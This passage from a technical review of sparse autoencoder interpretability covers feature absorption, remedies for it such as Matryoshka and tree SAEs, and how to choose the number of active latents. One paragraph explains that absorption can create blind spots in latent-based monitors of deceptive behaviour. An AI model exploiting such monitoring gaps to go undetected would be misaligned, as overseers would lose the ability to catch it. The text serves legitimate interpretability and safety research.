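With the toy frequencies this is $0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$. It falls steadily as absorption grows, provided that parent and child ever occur together.

Full absorption has a lower L1 penalty than separate latents even if we fix the length of the child latent's direction at 1 (0.27 against 0.30). Fixing the length matters because it otherwise grows from 1 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, and an SAE can always lower an L1 penalty by lengthening its directions, without changing its reconstructions. The proof's scope is a more serious concern than the length, because it only compares codes within a single family, for perpendicular features of fixed strength. It shows that a slightly absorbed code has a lower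 L1 penalty than separate latents, but not that full absorption is the best code overall or that training will find it.

When feature strengths vary, absorption becomes partial. A child latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent latent makes up any shortfall. Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength a little and found that, with both features at full strength, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent did not fire. Partial absorption also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. In another run, 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, and the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when the two occurred together.

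Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. That experiment had twelve features, with an average of 2.14 active per input, but the SAE could use only 2 latents per input. Giving each feature its own latent would exceed that limit, whereas absorption brings the average down to 1.90. The result therefore shows that too tight a limit produces absorption, but not what a looser limit would do.

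An SAE latent can't learn every possible exception to a general feature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that a single ReLU latent can fire on exactly a chosen set of inputs only if a flat boundary separates that set from all other inputs. But when activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many exceptions probably meet this condition.

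### Why sparse codes reject hierarchies

A newer theory is not restricted to one family of codes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every locally optimal code must meet when the loss is reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, whatever process generated the data. One condition links the angle $\theta$ between two latents' directions to how the latents fire. The quantity $(z_2 - \bar{z}_2)/\bar{z}_2$, where $z_2$ is the value of latent 2 and $\bar{z}_2$ is its average, must cover a range that includes $-\cos\theta$ on the inputs where latent 1 is off.

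Suppose latent 1 stands for "dog" and latent 2 for "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the rescaled value is always −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents have the same direction. A dictionary with distinct latents for "dog" and "labrador", both firing on labradors, is therefore never optimal.

Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces the "dog" latent with latents for individual breeds, while absorption narrows it to "a dog of none of the listed breeds". Mutually exclusive latents satisfy the condition at any angle if each is off at least half the time.

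Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of the more active latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found none that violated the condition. The same SAE did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly through hierarchical pairs. For example, a latent that responded to French loanwords in English text fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Training therefore removes strict hierarchies between latents on the training text, but they can still appear on unfamiliar text. If an SAE has no latent that fires only alongside another, we can't conclude that the network lacks hierarchical features.

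The theory covers only L1 penalties and assumes an ideal encoder. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Only strict hierarchies violate this condition, so a child latent that sometimes reaches full strength without its parent can satisfy it.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a simpler argument in *C2R* that also covers TopK. As with composition, one latent along the combined direction of parent and child has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents. Under TopK, the combined latent frees one of the $k$ places, which the SAE can use to reduce its error elsewhere. The argument assumes that both codes reconstruct equally well, which is true only if the strengths of parent and child stay in a fixed ratio.

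### The missing S in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. The model's task was to name the first letter of a word after seeing a few worked examples. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the whole activation. They then treated the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe as a detector for that letter.

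No SAE's latents matched the probes. At low L0, the letter latents tended to have high precision (they seldom fired on the wrong words) and low recall (they missed many of the right ones). At high L0, the pattern reversed. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as ideal settings, because the best L0 differed between letters. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

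Absorption would explain the low recall at low L0, but so could other faults. *A is for Absorption* therefore traces a single case in an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

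Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe direction.

Chanin and colleagues ran two interventions to test whether the model uses that contribution. In the first, they set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for "S" fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered it by more than 6, while removing any other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. In the second, they deleted the probe's direction from latent 1085 before removing the latent, and the effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the letter component of the "short" latent, not on the rest of what that latent represents. This is strong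 evidence for absorption because it links the latent that failed to fire, the latent that replaced it and the model's behaviour.

### Measuring absorption, and why tuning doesn't remove it

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a metric. A latent may miss a word because the letter's feature has split into two latents, rather than because of absorption. One Gemma Scope SAE, for example, has one latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L", and a reader can easily use both. The metric therefore starts by collecting all the main latents for a letter, adding them to a small classifier one at a time as long as each addition raises F1 by more than 0.03.

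Next it finds the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire. For each of these words, it estimates how much each active latent affects the model's answer. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the second largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

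This metric probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly, and cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. After that, the model moves the letter information to another token, so removing latents at the original word no longer changes the answer. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, but they report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results. A version of the metric is now part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Shi and colleagues note that a recent audit of SAEBench, which advised against two of its other scores, did not examine this one.

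Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. A lower L0 increases the reward for firing one latent instead of two, and a wider dictionary contains more single-word latents, each of which can absorb a general feature.

Setting L0 high makes the letter latents fire on many words that don't begin with the letter. Narrowing the dictionary leaves fewer latents that could absorb anything, but only because it removes latents for specific concepts. Chanin and colleagues conclude that tuning width and L0 can reduce absorption but not solve it.

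Peng and colleagues' experiments on embedding models suggest a more hopeful answer, since their general latent for "a" survived when the SAE could use 128 latents per input instead of 32. The type of objective may explain part of the difference. An L1 penalty rewards absorption at any setting, and Dorrell shows that with unlimited width the L1 loss is lowest when every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. A TopK limit rewards absorption only while the active latent it frees can be used to reduce reconstruction error. That error can run out in a toy model, but a language model's reconstruction is never perfect, so there is nearly always some left to reduce. Jin and colleagues still measured an absorption rate of 19% in a BatchTopK SAE of width 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B, with 100 active latents allowed per token.

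The absorption rate also varies between models. With the same limit, Jin and colleagues measured 15% on Llama 3 8B but 0.7% on Qwen3 8B. Absorption might be rare in Qwen3 8B, or the chosen layer might hold little information about first letters.

### Three ways to keep the general latent firing

If sparsity alone favours absorption, a remedy has to add something to the training objective or to the structure of the SAE.

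A team that included Bussmann and Nanda introduced Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, in 2025. The latents have a fixed order, and the training loss treats the first few as a small dictionary, those plus the next few as a larger one, and so on. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and training minimises the sum of their errors. In the version that Jin and colleagues trained, the nested dictionaries held 1/32, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the latents.

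Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent, but the child latent appears only in a larger one. When both features are on, the small dictionary can't use the child latent, so any shortfall in the parent latent's activation becomes reconstruction error. In the toy case with an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, absorption of degree $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the small dictionary's error on these inputs and reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the parent latent still fires at 95% of its proper strength.

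The protection depends on the parent entering before the child, because the two can still merge if they enter at the same stage. The small dictionaries also make hedging more likely. A dictionary with a parent latent but no child latent reconstructs best if the parent's direction includes some of the child's (a fifth, in the toy case).

**Cross-sample consistency regularisation (C2R)**, from Jin and colleagues, adds a batch-wide penalty to an ordinary SAE. For each latent, the method finds the other latent with the most similar direction. It measures each one's activity over the batch as the square root of the sum of its squared values, adds the two results, and multiplies the total by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, so latents with perpendicular directions incur no penalty.

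The square root penalizes spreading a concept over two latents. In 100 inputs from the toy case, the parent is on in 25 and the child in 5 of those. Separate latents have sizes $\sqrt{25}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, which add up to 7.24. With full absorption, the parent latent fires on 20 inputs and the child latent on 5 at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the sizes are $\sqrt{20}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, which add up to 7.63.

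When absorption is slight, however, the sizes alone favour the wrong code, since their sum in this example is lowest at $\delta = 1/3$. Jin and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only above a threshold level of absorption, which is lower when the parent often occurs alone. Of the absorbing pairs they checked in a real SAE, 88% were above the threshold. Below it, the method depends on the cosine factor, which shrinks to zero as the directions become perpendicular.

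Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B, with five training runs per method and 100 active latents per token. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar directions, much as Till had proposed. The output score is similar to loss recovered, but measures damage to all of the model's next-token probabilities.

| Method | Absorption rate | Output score | Average similarity to nearest latent |
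|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 96.2% | 0.33 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 96.2% | 0.10 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 96.3% | 0.10 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 96.0% | 0.19 |

In these runs, Matryoshka SAEs had about half the absorption rate of C2R, although Jin and colleagues at one point credit C2R with the lowest rate. Matryoshka SAEs also had less absorption on Llama 3 8B, at 3.5% against 4.1%, and C2R had less only on Qwen3 8B. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE is within the margin of error. Its main strength is that it does not worsen reconstruction, whereas the Matryoshka SAEs left about 6% more of the damage in place than BatchTopK did.

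C2R loses that strength when its penalty is weighted more heavily. Doubling the weight cut absorption from 5.9% to 4.3% in a single run but lowered the output score from 96.3% to 95.2%. Jin and colleagues add that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the code. It arranges the latents in levels and gives each latent below the first level either a parent on an earlier level or no parent. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first level must reconstruct the activation by itself, the first two levels must reconstruct it together, and so on. At intervals during training, the method moves child latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors.

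Absorption can't occur between an assigned parent and its child, because silencing the parent would silence the child too. It can still occur if "short" ends up under another parent or none. On GPT-2 Small, Cao and colleagues found that the tree's absorption rates were close to those of Matryoshka SAEs and clearly below those of TopK at every L0 they tried from 32 to 80. The tree also reconstructed activations better than either. A fourth design, which adapts the matching pursuit algorithm to learn hierarchies, reconstructed best but had more absorption than TopK, so good reconstruction doesn't imply that general latents fire whenever they should.

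The rigid tree structure leaves more latents permanently inactive than in other SAEs, although moving them to new parents helps. A parent may also fire when its child does but be unrelated to it in meaning. In one tree, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was the apparent parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired very weakly on political text. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both latents to align with the child concept, as measured by a probe. More pairs passed this stricter test in tree SAEs than in the other designs, but some of the pairs assigned by the tree SAEs still failed it.

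### Does a gap matter if the reader knows about it?

An absorbed code loses no information. A reader who sees the "short" latent fire already knows that the word begins with S, so a second latent for the first letter adds little. This is a reasonable defence of sparsity for someone who reads the code of a single text and has a good description of every active latent. Chanin and colleagues suggest that absorption could also be useful, since the mismatch it creates between a latent's encoder and decoder might reveal which features form a hierarchy.

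The defence fails when someone uses the general latent by itself. In the toy case, a detector built on the parent latent never raises a false alarm but misses a fifth of the parent's occurrences. Adding the absorbing latents would recover the missed occurrences, but there may be very many of these latents. For the letter L, a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 because the feature had split into two latents, and each further latent added less than 0.01. We could instead sum every active latent's contribution along the probe's direction, but that requires a probe, which is already a better detector than the latent.

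Monitoring is harder still, because nobody has a full list of the cases a monitor needs to catch. Chanin and colleagues give bias and deceptive behaviour as examples of what a monitor might track. If a more specific latent has absorbed one kind of deception, the general latent won't fire on it, just as it doesn't fire on honest text. The examples that activate the general latent most strongly won't reveal the gap, since they show only where it fires. A developer can test for gaps that someone has thought of, as with first letters, but can't locate the others just by knowing that latents have exceptions.

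Absorption also complicates circuit tracing, in which researchers work out which latents lead to a given output. In the layer 3 SAE, the path to the answer "S" runs through latent 6510 for most S-words but through latent 1085 for "short". An explanation that uses only the letter latents is simple but wrong for some words, and completing it requires a separate entry for every word whose latent absorbs the letter.

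The same problem appears when researchers try to change the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's first letter and switched on the one for another letter, to see whether the model would give the new letter as its answer. The edits worked better in the narrower SAEs, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. These are average results, and even in the best SAEs the edit changed the answer completely to the new letter for some words and had no effect on others.

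## Is there a correct number of active units?

The best theoretical argument for a sparse code comes from signal processing. Even with a known dictionary, infinitely many weighted sums of its directions can equal the same vector. In 2003, Donoho and Elad proved that, under a certain condition, one of these sums uses fewer directions than all the others.

The condition depends on the dictionary's mutual coherence $m$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. If a sum has fewer than

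$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

active units, every other sum for the same vector has more. To see why, take two different sums for one vector and subtract one from the other. This leaves a set of weighted directions that add up to zero. The rest of the set must cancel the direction with the largest weight, and each of them can cancel at most a fraction $m$ of it, so there are at least $1/m$ of them. The two sums therefore have at least $1 + 1/m$ active units between them. With $m = 0.1$ that is 11, so a sum with five active units has no rival with fewer than six.

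Real SAEs are far outside this range. One widely used Gemma Scope SAE has about 125 active latents per token (Chanin, 2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*). A large dictionary also has a minimum coherence, which *The Sparsity Gap* (2010) gives as $\sqrt{(N-d)/(d(N-1))}$ for $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions. For 32,768 latents and the 2,304 dimensions of a Gemma 2 2B activation, this is about 0.02, so the theorem covers at most 25 active latents even if the directions are spread out perfectly. In practice, they are spread less evenly. In the BatchTopK SAEs of Jin and colleagues, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.33, so the coherence is at least that high and the theorem covers at most two active latents.

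A sparse code can be unique well above the theorem's limit. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives a looser condition. If every set of $d$ directions is linearly independent, any code with fewer than $(d+1)/2$ active units is unique, which allows up to 1,152 for Gemma. But nobody can check every such set in a large dictionary, whereas coherence is easy to compute.

The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem than its limit. It assumes the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. It also requires exact reconstruction, and SAEs always leave some error. For noisy data, *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove $\ell^1/\ell^0$-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) states a weaker guarantee, that the recovered code is close to the true one. The theorem also doesn't account for which features tend to occur together. Co-occurrence matters a great deal when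 an SAE learns the dictionary from data, though not when the dictionary is fixed.

### What happens when L0 is slightly too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied this learning problem with artificial activations in *Sparse but Wrong*. They chose the features themselves, so they knew how many were active per input on average, which they call the true L0. They then trained SAEs with an L0 below, at and above this number.

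Their smallest model has five features with perpendicular directions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features exactly. The experimenters then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature, but no component of one another's features.

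When they made the correlations negative, the four latents gained a negative component of the shared feature instead. Without correlation, the latents did not mix features. Negative correlations are very common in language, since most topics rarely appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two seldom occur in the same text.

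This is a form of hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features because the SAE has too few latents, or too few active ones, to represent them separately. Researchers first described hedging in SAEs with too few latents. It lowers the reconstruction error at a given L0, unlike composition and absorption, which lower L0 without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose that two perpendicular features are both on at strength 1, but the SAE can use only the latent for the first. A correct latent reconstructs the first feature and misses the second, which gives an error of 1. If the latent's direction tilts towards the second feature by a tenth, the error falls to 0.80. When the first feature occurs alone, the same tilt raises the error only from 0 to 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error unless the first feature occurs alone more than 20 times as often as the SAE misses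 the second. For a tilt of a hundredth, this threshold rises to 200 times.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, a small tilt away from the correct dictionary always lowers the expected error. Gradient-based training will therefore move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

However, the proof doesn't fully match the experiments. It covers SAEs without offsets, where every missed feature favours a positive tilt, whether or not the features are correlated. The trained SAEs showed no mixing when features were uncorrelated and negative mixing when they were negatively correlated. The paper attributes the negative components to the same mechanism, but the formula in the proof contains the product of two positive strengths, which can't be negative. The trained SAEs probably differed because they had offsets. The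 decoder's offset can supply the average amount of a missed feature, so a tilt helps only if that feature is more or less common than average when the latent fires.

### Why the usual plot favours the wrong dictionary

The larger model in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 randomly correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with 50 latents recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

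Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the correct directions and also limited it to five active latents. Its reconstruction error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong directions. The trained SAE had the lower error at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents bore little resemblance to the features.

Training can find a dictionary with lower error than the correct one even when L0 is only one too low. The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a model with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. With four active latents, the correct dictionary had an error of 0.53, while the dictionary that training found had an error of 0.42.

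These results undermine the usual practice of judging SAEs by plotting sparsity against reconstruction. A training method that always found the correct features would reconstruct activations worse than an ordinary SAE at any L0 below the true one, and reviewers would probably reject it. The plot can still show how much of the activation a code leaves out, but lower error at a given L0 isn't evidence that the latents are closer to the network's features.

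The results are also evidence against the weaker claim that, of two codes with equal reconstruction error, the one with fewer active latents is better. With five active latents, the wrong dictionary has an error of 2.73 and the correct one has an error of 4.88. The correct dictionary therefore needs more than five to reach 2.73, so at that error the sparser code comes from the wrong dictionary.

### Too high is easier to fix than too low

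An L0 above the true value also damages the latents, but for a different reason. With more active latents than it needs, an SAE can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly using many different dictionaries, so the reconstruction error no longer identifies the correct one. In the model with 50 features, an SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed features in some latents, but many were still correct. In the model with 20 features, an L0 of 6 instead of 5 caused only slight damage, but an L0 of 8 ruined most of the latents. Latents for rare features degraded first when L0 was too high, and those for common features when it was too low.

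The L0 at which training starts also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the model with 50 features, moving L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and then holding it there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at 20 ended with the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training at a low L0 actively optimises the mixtures and so leaves the SAE in a local minimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve. No such pressure exists when L0 is too high, so a researcher who doesn't know the right value has reason to start high and work down.

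Another option, described in the post, is to train an SAE to minimise the sum of two reconstruction errors, one at a low L0 and the other at a high L0. With the right balance between the two errors, the SAE recovered all 20 features. The low-L0 error seems to rule out the arbitrary solutions that a high L0 permits, while the high-L0 error discourages hedging. The post doesn't test this on a language model.

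### Looking for the right L0 without knowing the features

For a real network, nobody has a list of features to compare with the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain part of the same extra feature, their directions should resemble each other more than they otherwise would. For $h$ latents with directions $d_1, \dots, d_h$, the measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

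$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

If two latents for perpendicular features both include the same third feature with a weight of 0.2, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.04. For comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so widespread mixing of this size would stand out.

In the model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the experimenters put the features into 40 dimensions, which made their directions overlap. They also trained SAEs with only 25 latents, which can represent at most half the features. An average of 7.6 of the 25 most common features are active per input. For these SAEs, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, and the latents were cleanest there too, although they still mixed in some of the features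 that had no latent. The correct L0 is thus lower for a narrower SAE.

The theoretical support for $c_{\text{dec}}$ is limited. The accompanying proof shows only that it is higher for a dictionary in which several latents share an extra feature than for a perfect dictionary, and a dictionary can be wrong in other ways. A training method that penalises similar directions, such as OrtSAE, would lower $c_{\text{dec}}$ directly, whether or not its latents matched the network's features.

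### An elbow near 200 in two language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and a range of L0 values on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. They also evaluated the SAEs with sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier that uses only a few latents can detect a labelled concept. Performance over more than 100 probing tasks peaked at about the same L0. This agreement is encouraging because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels.

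They also looked at the SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Most had an L0 below 100, whereas their own experiments on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B suggested that the correct L0 was 200–250. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They may well be right, but their experiments cover only a few layers of two small models, at a single width. The public SAEs cover many models, layers and widths, and the correct L0 presumably differs between them.

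Other evidence from Gemma 2 2B points to lower values. When Chanin and colleagues studied absorption, the latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 100. The results probably differ because the tests treat false alarms differently. The first-letter test counts an error whenever a latent fires on the wrong word. A sparse probe can learn its own threshold and ignore weak firing, so, as Chanin points out, it doesn't penalise latents that fire too often. The peak near 200 is therefore better evidence about the latents' directions than about whether they fire on the right tokens.

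Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their measure, $c_{\text{dec}}$, can't pinpoint the best L0. Llama's curve has a clear minimum, but Gemma's at layer 5 is nearly flat over a wide range above the elbow, which includes its lowest point. The measure also matches sparse probing less closely at high L0. They recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where these exist. It may be most useful for models of biology or chemistry, for which researchers often have no labelled concepts to test.

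A single L0 can also be too low for some latents and too high for others. The experimenters looked for this by measuring how far training activations point along each latent's direction. If latents mix features very little, most readings should be close to zero. The readings spread widely at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and were much more concentrated at 200. At 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group had very high values. The experimenters suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features.

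BatchTopK is prone to this because, unlike JumpReLU, it applies one threshold to all latents. At layer 12 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 250–300 for JumpReLU SAEs and about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs. JumpReLU also did much better at sparse probing when L0 was high. The best L0 therefore depends on the SAE's design, even for one layer and width.

### A harder test with known features

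The toy models in *Sparse but Wrong* are tiny, and most have no overlap between features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs under more realistic conditions, using a much larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, many are correlated, and a few are common while most are rare. The true L0 is 34. The features overlap so much that Donoho and Elad's theorem would apply only when at most three are active at once.

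The recommended SAE for this dataset has 4,096 latents, fewer than the dataset has features, because the same is presumably true of SAEs for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. No design recovered all the features at any setting, although the data fit the linear representation hypothesis exactly. When they scored each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1, about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97.

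A higher L0 increased recall and lowered precision, as with the first-letter latents in Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso settled on an L0 of 25 as a good value for most designs. This is below 34, as expected for SAEs too narrow to represent the rarer features.

But the best value depends on the measure. In a later set of SAEs trained on the same data, Chanin found that F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for four of the five designs, and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka SAEs. The similarity between the latents' directions and those of the true features rose slightly with L0 or levelled off. So someone who wants latents that fire at the right times would choose a lower L0 than someone who wants accurate directions.

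*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the comparison to an L0 of 100, about three times the true value. For each true feature, it measures the similarity of the closest latent direction and then averages over features:

| Design | L0 = 20 | L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Every design matched the true directions better at an L0 of 100. The comparison between designs is less reliable. Matryoshka SAEs come last here but had the best directions in the runs of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who used a related measure and different training settings. Both sets of runs contradict the toy-model result that every measure is best at the true L0.

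SynthSAEBench also provides more evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction. SAEs based on matching pursuit, which choose their latents one at a time instead of all at once, reconstructed the data best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well. A more flexible encoder can apparently use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error, so low error can be misleading even when L0 is close to the true value.

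### Letting the number vary by input

The true L0 is an average, and individual inputs can have many more or fewer active features. BatchTopK allows some variation around its average. An earlier paper, *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), similarly proposes distributing a limited number of matches between tokens and latents where they are most useful.

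Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, object that the variation in how many latents BatchTopK gives each token is largely incidental. A token gets many latents if many of its readings are high, but those readings may come from redundant latents or noise instead of distinct concepts. In their design, a separate small network predicts from each activation how many latents it needs. In their image examples, a single flying eagle needs few latents, and a smiling man in sunglasses showing off his lobsters needs more.

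To train this predictor, the method replaces TopK's sharp cut-off with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to the predicted number. This creates a loophole, because the SAE can store information in latents with tiny but non-zero weights, so the method freezes the predictor and switches to a sharp cut-off near the end of training.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) ties the number of active latents to the complexity of the text. It trains a linear probe to predict a complexity score from the activation, then converts the score into a number of latents. This assumes that texts with higher scores activate more features in the network. That is plausible, but a model might represent a difficult passage with a few specialised features.

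Neither design determines the correct average number of active latents. SoftSAE penalises the predictor when its average exceeds a limit set by the researcher, who still has to choose between, say, 50 and 200. In AdaptiveK, the average depends on how the researcher converts complexity scores into numbers of latents.

Another design, Top-AFA, comes closer to choosing the average number of active units on its own. It assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of an activation is about the sum of the squared strengths of its features. It adds latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that Top-AFA still has a setting that may affect L0, and that it seems to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. *ClasSAE* (2026) leaves Top-AFA out of a comparison of designs at an L0 of about 380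 because Top-AFA selects its own L0. The high L0 in that comparison suggests that not all current work aims for very sparse codes.

The training method can also affect L0 less directly. On the toy model with 50 features, JumpReLU SAEs trained with a recipe from Anthropic ended up near the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 during training by starting high and lowering it until $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to rise. This worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is nearly flat around the best L0 and responds slowly to changes. Description length is another criterion, but they object that it can't select an L0 for a given width, since it only compares SAEs with about the same reconstruction error.

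### Does a real model have a true L0?

The experiments on Gemma and Llama indicate that, for a given layer, width and SAE design, latents get worse when L0 falls below a certain range. A lower L0 is therefore not always better, but these results don't establish that the model itself has a definite number of active features. Artificial data has such a number because someone chose the features and decided when each is active.

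In a real model, there may be no sharp line between a feature being on and off. A feature at a hundredth of its usual strength counts as much towards the true L0 as one at full strength, although an SAE could hardly detect it and the model might not use it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary widely in SynthSAEBench, F1 fell for every SAE design, because weak features are hard to distinguish from interference. A researcher would have to choose a minimum strength for a feature to count as on, and the number of active features would depend on that choice.

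The count also depends on what qualifies as one feature. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The day is a single variable, but describing a position on a circle takes two perpendicular directions. An SAE could instead give each day its own latent, so the same activation could have one or two active units, depending on the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their data leaves out such cases, but argue that SAEs that fail on purely linear features are unlikely to succeed on more complicated ones.

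In the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked what SAEs should aim for if a model has almost infinitely many features, each rarer than the last. The reply was that width and L0 are separate questions, and that any one input would hopefully still activate only a small number of features. Whether it does depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, as in one case that Peng and colleagues analyse, the ten most common features account for 94% of all activations, and L0 hardly changes as the dictionary grows. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, the pattern SynthSAEBench is based on, quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles the number active per input, so L0 keeps rising with the width of the dictionary and no single value is correct for the model as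 a whole.

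## Do people and language models find sparser codes easier to understand?

Even if a model has no true L0, a sparse code could still be worth having because people find it easier to read. A lower L0 might help in two ways. A reader might be able to describe more accurately when each latent fires, and might work out what the model represents on one input more easily from a list of twenty active latents than from a list of two hundred. Nearly all the experiments deal with single latents.

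### Ratings by people

Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken and colleagues' team, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. His scores reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the unit and the next tokens that the unit made more likely. The team considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8, and a score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't think of any meaning. Many neurons seem to have one meaning if we look only at their strongest activations, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Over 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

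This is good evidence that an SAE's latents are easier to understand than neurons, although it comes from one rater and a one-layer model. The study didn't compare sparser SAEs with denser ones, so it isn't evidence about the effect of L0.

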